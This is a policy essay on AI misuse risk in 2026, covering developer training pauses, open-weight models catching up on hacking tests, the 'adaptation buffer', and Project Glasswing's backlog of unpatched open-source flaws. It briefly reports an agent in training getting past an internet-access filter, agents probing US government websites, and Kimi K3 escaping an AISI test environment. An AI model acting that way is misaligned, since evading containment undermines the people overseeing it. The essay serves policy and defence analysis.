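Developers responded to the summer's incidents by stopping some of their own work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

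OpenAI paused training again in September. An agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

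These pauses acted directly on the source of the harm. The agents were still on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them without having to find users or recall copies. The pauses also show that a developer can pause quickly, even with a lot of money at stake.

The companies themselves decided to pause and to restart, however, and no law required either. The pauses also did not noticeably slow frontier development. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by 1 December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have done much of the work on that model before it paused, but two weeks in August was short anyway compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on AISI's tests. The companies seem to have used the time for their stated aim of making training safer, not to give everyone else longer to prepare.

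### When open-weight models catch up

Once an open-weight model has the capabilities a harm requires, that harm no longer depends on frontier models. Neither limits on new training nor an order like the June one against Fable 5 can then stop people who run the open-weight model themselves.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That was less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all the steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

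One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, and the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6 from February and far below the 28.5 of the best American models. An attacker may care more about the best attempt than the average. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, each failed attempt might raise an alarm.

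Kimi K3 had not matched the frontier on harder tasks. CAISI also tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved full control, the most serious result, on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but had no verified success on the company's hardest set of challenges.

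| Capability | First shown in a closed model | Shown in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finish The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Finish it in most attempts | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Not yet shown |
| Solve Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Not yet shown |
| Come close to experts on a test of biology troubleshooting | By August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
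| Help many novices complete difficult laboratory work | Not yet shown in a trial | Not yet shown |

The biology result comes from tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. Limits on new models cannot remove written advice that published models already give, though Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that few novices could complete the practical work with advice from models of that period.

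In August, The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported that Kimi K3, an open model, had also escaped from one of AISI's test environments. Frontier Security, which disclosed the escape, said the model had not tried to break into anyone else's systems. The company's account is the only evidence so far, and the escape may reflect a badly built environment as much as the model's behavior. But anyone can now run Kimi K3 as an agent, and no developer could pause all the copies as OpenAI paused its own models.

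There is little public evidence that attackers used open-weight models in 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. But these analyses would miss most attacks that used a downloaded model, because they draw on what the companies see on their own services. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days, but does not name the model.

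Lawfare points out that open-weight models are improving quickly and that security researchers are getting better at using them to find flaws. Attackers could learn the same methods, which weakens the case for restricting a model such as Mythos Preview to selected defenders. But the browser tests support the restriction, because more than three months after Mythos Preview was announced, Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model, still could not achieve full control, one of the most damaging kinds of attack.

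Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models may have comparable abilities on Zero Energy in 2027. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured earlier also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April. It could take longer because the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol was unusually large. It could also take longer if China adopted its draft licensing rule and refused to let its leading developers publish their next models.

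## What the delay can be used for

Controls on chips and frontier training cannot permanently stop a capability from spreading, so their value depends largely on what people do before it spreads. Even Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may affect only when a capability becomes available and to whom. A delay of a few months can be very valuable if software companies, hospitals and governments use it to prepare; otherwise, it mostly postpones the harm.

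### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this preparation "adaptation". They define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They compare it to adaptation in climate policy, which limits the damage from warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

In their account, somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Upstream controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

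- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly.
- **Defence** makes it less likely that the use succeeds.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after it has succeeded.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid or another vital system. Governments can help prevent the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups together and by getting better at spotting intruders. Operators can defend against it by using AI to find and patch flaws and by warning each other about attacks. If the grid goes down anyway, hospitals can run on backup power, engineers who have rehearsed a restart can restore supply sooner, and compensation can spread the cost.

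Backup power works whichever AI model the attackers used, or if they used none. State attackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without AI. Such measures are therefore a fairly safe investment when nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits.

Adaptation is often slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They therefore recommend staged release, which gives people more time to adapt, and suggest using the most advanced models for defence while widely available ones lag behind. Lennart Heim, one of Bernardi's co-authors, also co-wrote the papers on compute controls and falling training costs discussed earlier, so supporting adaptation does not imply opposing upstream controls.

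### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner named the available time the "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a capability appears in a frontier model, or when people can clearly see it coming, to when it is widely available.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training the best model of the day costs more each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. The ability to help a novice hack a power grid is a fixed capability. Building a model that has it becomes cheaper each year after the first one, so anyone trying to restrict it has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and every landowner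 came under suspicion.

Limited controls can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability. Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start preparing sooner. A convincing forecast made six months earlier gives them as much extra time as a six-month delay, without restricting anyone. But convincing people is difficult, because organisations are reluctant to spend money on a threat that no one has demonstrated.

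Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly and greatly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread, and the gains from better agent software make this plausible. Operators of critical infrastructure might also take too long to change their practices. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

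### Project Glasswing

A recent test of the idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and withheld it from the public.

The reason was a sudden improvement in turning software flaws into working attacks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test on 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic designed and ran the test. Every trial started from a crash that somebody had already found and left out several of the browser's other protections, so attacking a real user would be harder.

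About 50 partners had access at first. After about a month, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

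More is known about open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Help Net Security gives the counts for May, and a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives those for November:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
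| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose only from 6 to 12 per cent. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week and received about 150 new reports a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Patching them all at the same pace would take almost four years. This count exaggerates the work left, because some reports are wrong or repeat others, and Anthropic probably misses some unannounced patches.

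A single fix can be quick. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, though that average presumably leaves out the slow cases, because it covers only flaws that already had a patch, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. A flaw patched in two weeks would thus become public after about two months, well within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found between closed and open-weight models. The problem is the backlog, since about seven of every eight reported flaws still had no known patch by 2 November, nearly seven months after the announcement.

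Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check reports, write patches and distribute them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public list of individual findings instead of the dashboard total. It also reports that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, and the count does not show which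 explanation is right.

Other evidence suggests that the raw totals overstate the danger. Help Net Security reports that of eight published flaws that Mythos Preview rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service.

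VulnCheck also found that entries marked as duplicates had risen from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some may be the same flaw listed twice. But if other researchers are finding the flaws before they are patched, attackers may be finding them too.

### When others caught up with Mythos Preview

The length of the defenders' head start depends on what counts as a comparable model. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available as a hosted model within weeks, and it completed AISI's The Last Ones as often as Mythos Preview had in its first test. Anthropic offered Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Criminals who could get past either company's safeguards therefore had to wait nine weeks at most.

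People who wanted to run a model on their own computers waited longer. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 16 weeks after the announcement. CAISI found that the model could sometimes finish The Last Ones but could not take full control through the browser flaws, so the head start on that more dangerous skill was longer than 16 weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027.

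Glasswing gave well-staffed companies enough time to repair a lot of their own code, but volunteers could not keep up with the reports. A few more months at the same pace of patching would have changed that very little. Nobody knows how many attacks the early repairs prevented.

### Defences against biological weapons

Software companies can patch millions of machines overnight, but most defences against a pathogen are physical. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, outbreak detection systems, factories that can produce vaccines quickly, and broad treatments such as a universal flu vaccine.

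Toner gives no timetable, but experience suggests that several of these take years. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast and drew on many years of earlier research, and producing enough doses for most of the world took much longer. Scientists have been looking for a universal flu vaccine for decades. A delay of four to seven months would help a government stockpile masks but would be too short to develop a new vaccine.

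Other measures need less construction. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked.

Biological defence therefore depends more on early warning. Toner thought in 2025 that people could already foresee models helping novices to create known pathogens, so the buffer had begun. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit. If Toner was right, governments have had more than a year to prepare for a danger that no trial has yet shown, and they may have longer. That is a better position than in hacking, where models had the skill almost as soon as most organisations heard about it.

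### Objections to relying on delay

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, should come first. They regard nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a capability out of most people's hands, as brittle. One leak or one developer outside the scheme can defeat it, and people who trusted it may have built few other defences. They also think it concentrates power, because somebody has to decide who may have the capability.

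The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related argument about the burden of enforcement. It agrees that people can misuse AI, but points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium.

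Advocates of compute controls can reply that huge training clusters are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Rules on these clusters affect only a few companies, so they need not lead to monitoring everyone. Some harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, are also hard to recover from. The open-source figures show that resilience does not develop by itself, even after a clear public warning.

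This reply justifies a temporary limit on the largest training runs, but not a permanent ban on a fixed capability, which would eventually have to cover small developers and home computers. Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation but supports short delays, so the two sides may disagree less about a delay of a few months than about lasting controls.

The complaint about power is harder to answer. Anthropic decided which organisations got Mythos Preview. In June, the American government's order took Mythos 5 away even from the small group of customers Anthropic had chosen for it, and some of them got it back two weeks later. An upstream control meant to protect the public can therefore also deprive defenders of tools they use.

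*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the objection that restriction pushes use into unsupervised settings. Someone turned away by a hosted service can download a model and run it where no provider can see what they do. Offenders who make child abuse imagery already prefer offline models partly for this reason. Lawful users may also switch to downloaded models if they fear that a government will shut off the service they depend on.

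Supporters of upstream controls can answer that displacement requires another model to move to. Limits on chips and training also slow the developers of downloadable models, and the American rule on rented chips may already have contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Someone who moves to a weaker model can also do less. An attacker who switched from the best closed models to Kimi K3 in July would have lost any realistic chance of a full browser takeover.

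Both sides are right about different harms. When an older model is good enough, as in the bank fraud, restrictions on hosted services mainly push the offender to a model the provider can't monitor. But if no downloadable model can do the job yet, the restrictions still protect people until one can.

Others object that open models also serve defenders. AISI notes that an organisation can run one without sending data to a provider, which matters to a hospital or defence ministry that will not send its code to a foreign company. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

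The best reply is that a delay holds back attackers more than defenders, because defenders can ask for access to the stronger closed models, while attackers have to deceive the provider to get it. Delaying an open release postpones its benefits by a few months, but the risk from releasing a model is permanent. The argument holds only if ordinary defenders get access, and during 2026 few of them got the strongest models.

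### What makes a delay worthwhile

A delay reduces total harm only if it lasts long enough for people to build defences, defenders get the new capability before attackers do, and somebody pays for the work.

Suppose defences against a new kind of attack take 12 months to build, and attackers get the capability four months after defenders learn of it. People are then exposed for eight months, or five if controls on chips delay attackers by another three. But if defenders start work only after the first attacks, people are exposed for 12 months with or without the controls, and the delay only makes those months start later. If the defence takes ten years to build, the same delay only cuts the exposure from 116 months to 113. Extra delay doesn't help against a flaw that everybody has already patched.

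Frontier models also keep improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy network, while the maintainers were still working through the flaws from the spring. Each new capability starts another buffer before the last one has ended, so organisations need a permanent ability to make repairs quickly more than one round of preparation.

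Early access has reached only a small share of defenders. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50, including more from power, water and healthcare. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, so these 200 are at most about one in a thousand. But early access protects more than those 200, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also helps everyone who uses their software.

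A developer can help more defenders without giving more people access to its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 now scans customers' code, and that customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly. A criminal would have more trouble misusing such a service, though Anthropic would still have to check that customers own the code they submit.

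Most of the money has gone to finding flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026), and later another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits pay for use of a model, so they can help a maintainer draft a patch, but they do not pay the maintainer to review it. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

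Their workload has grown quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that duplicate reports from people using the same AI tools had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

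Governments and companies have started to respond. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Between May and July, companies and foundations announced at least five projects to help maintainers, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from the Linux Foundation. IBM and Red Hat announced theirs first, one to two months after Mythos Preview appeared. Most of the others came in mid-June or later, more than halfway through the 16 weeks before the planned publication of Kimi K3's weights.
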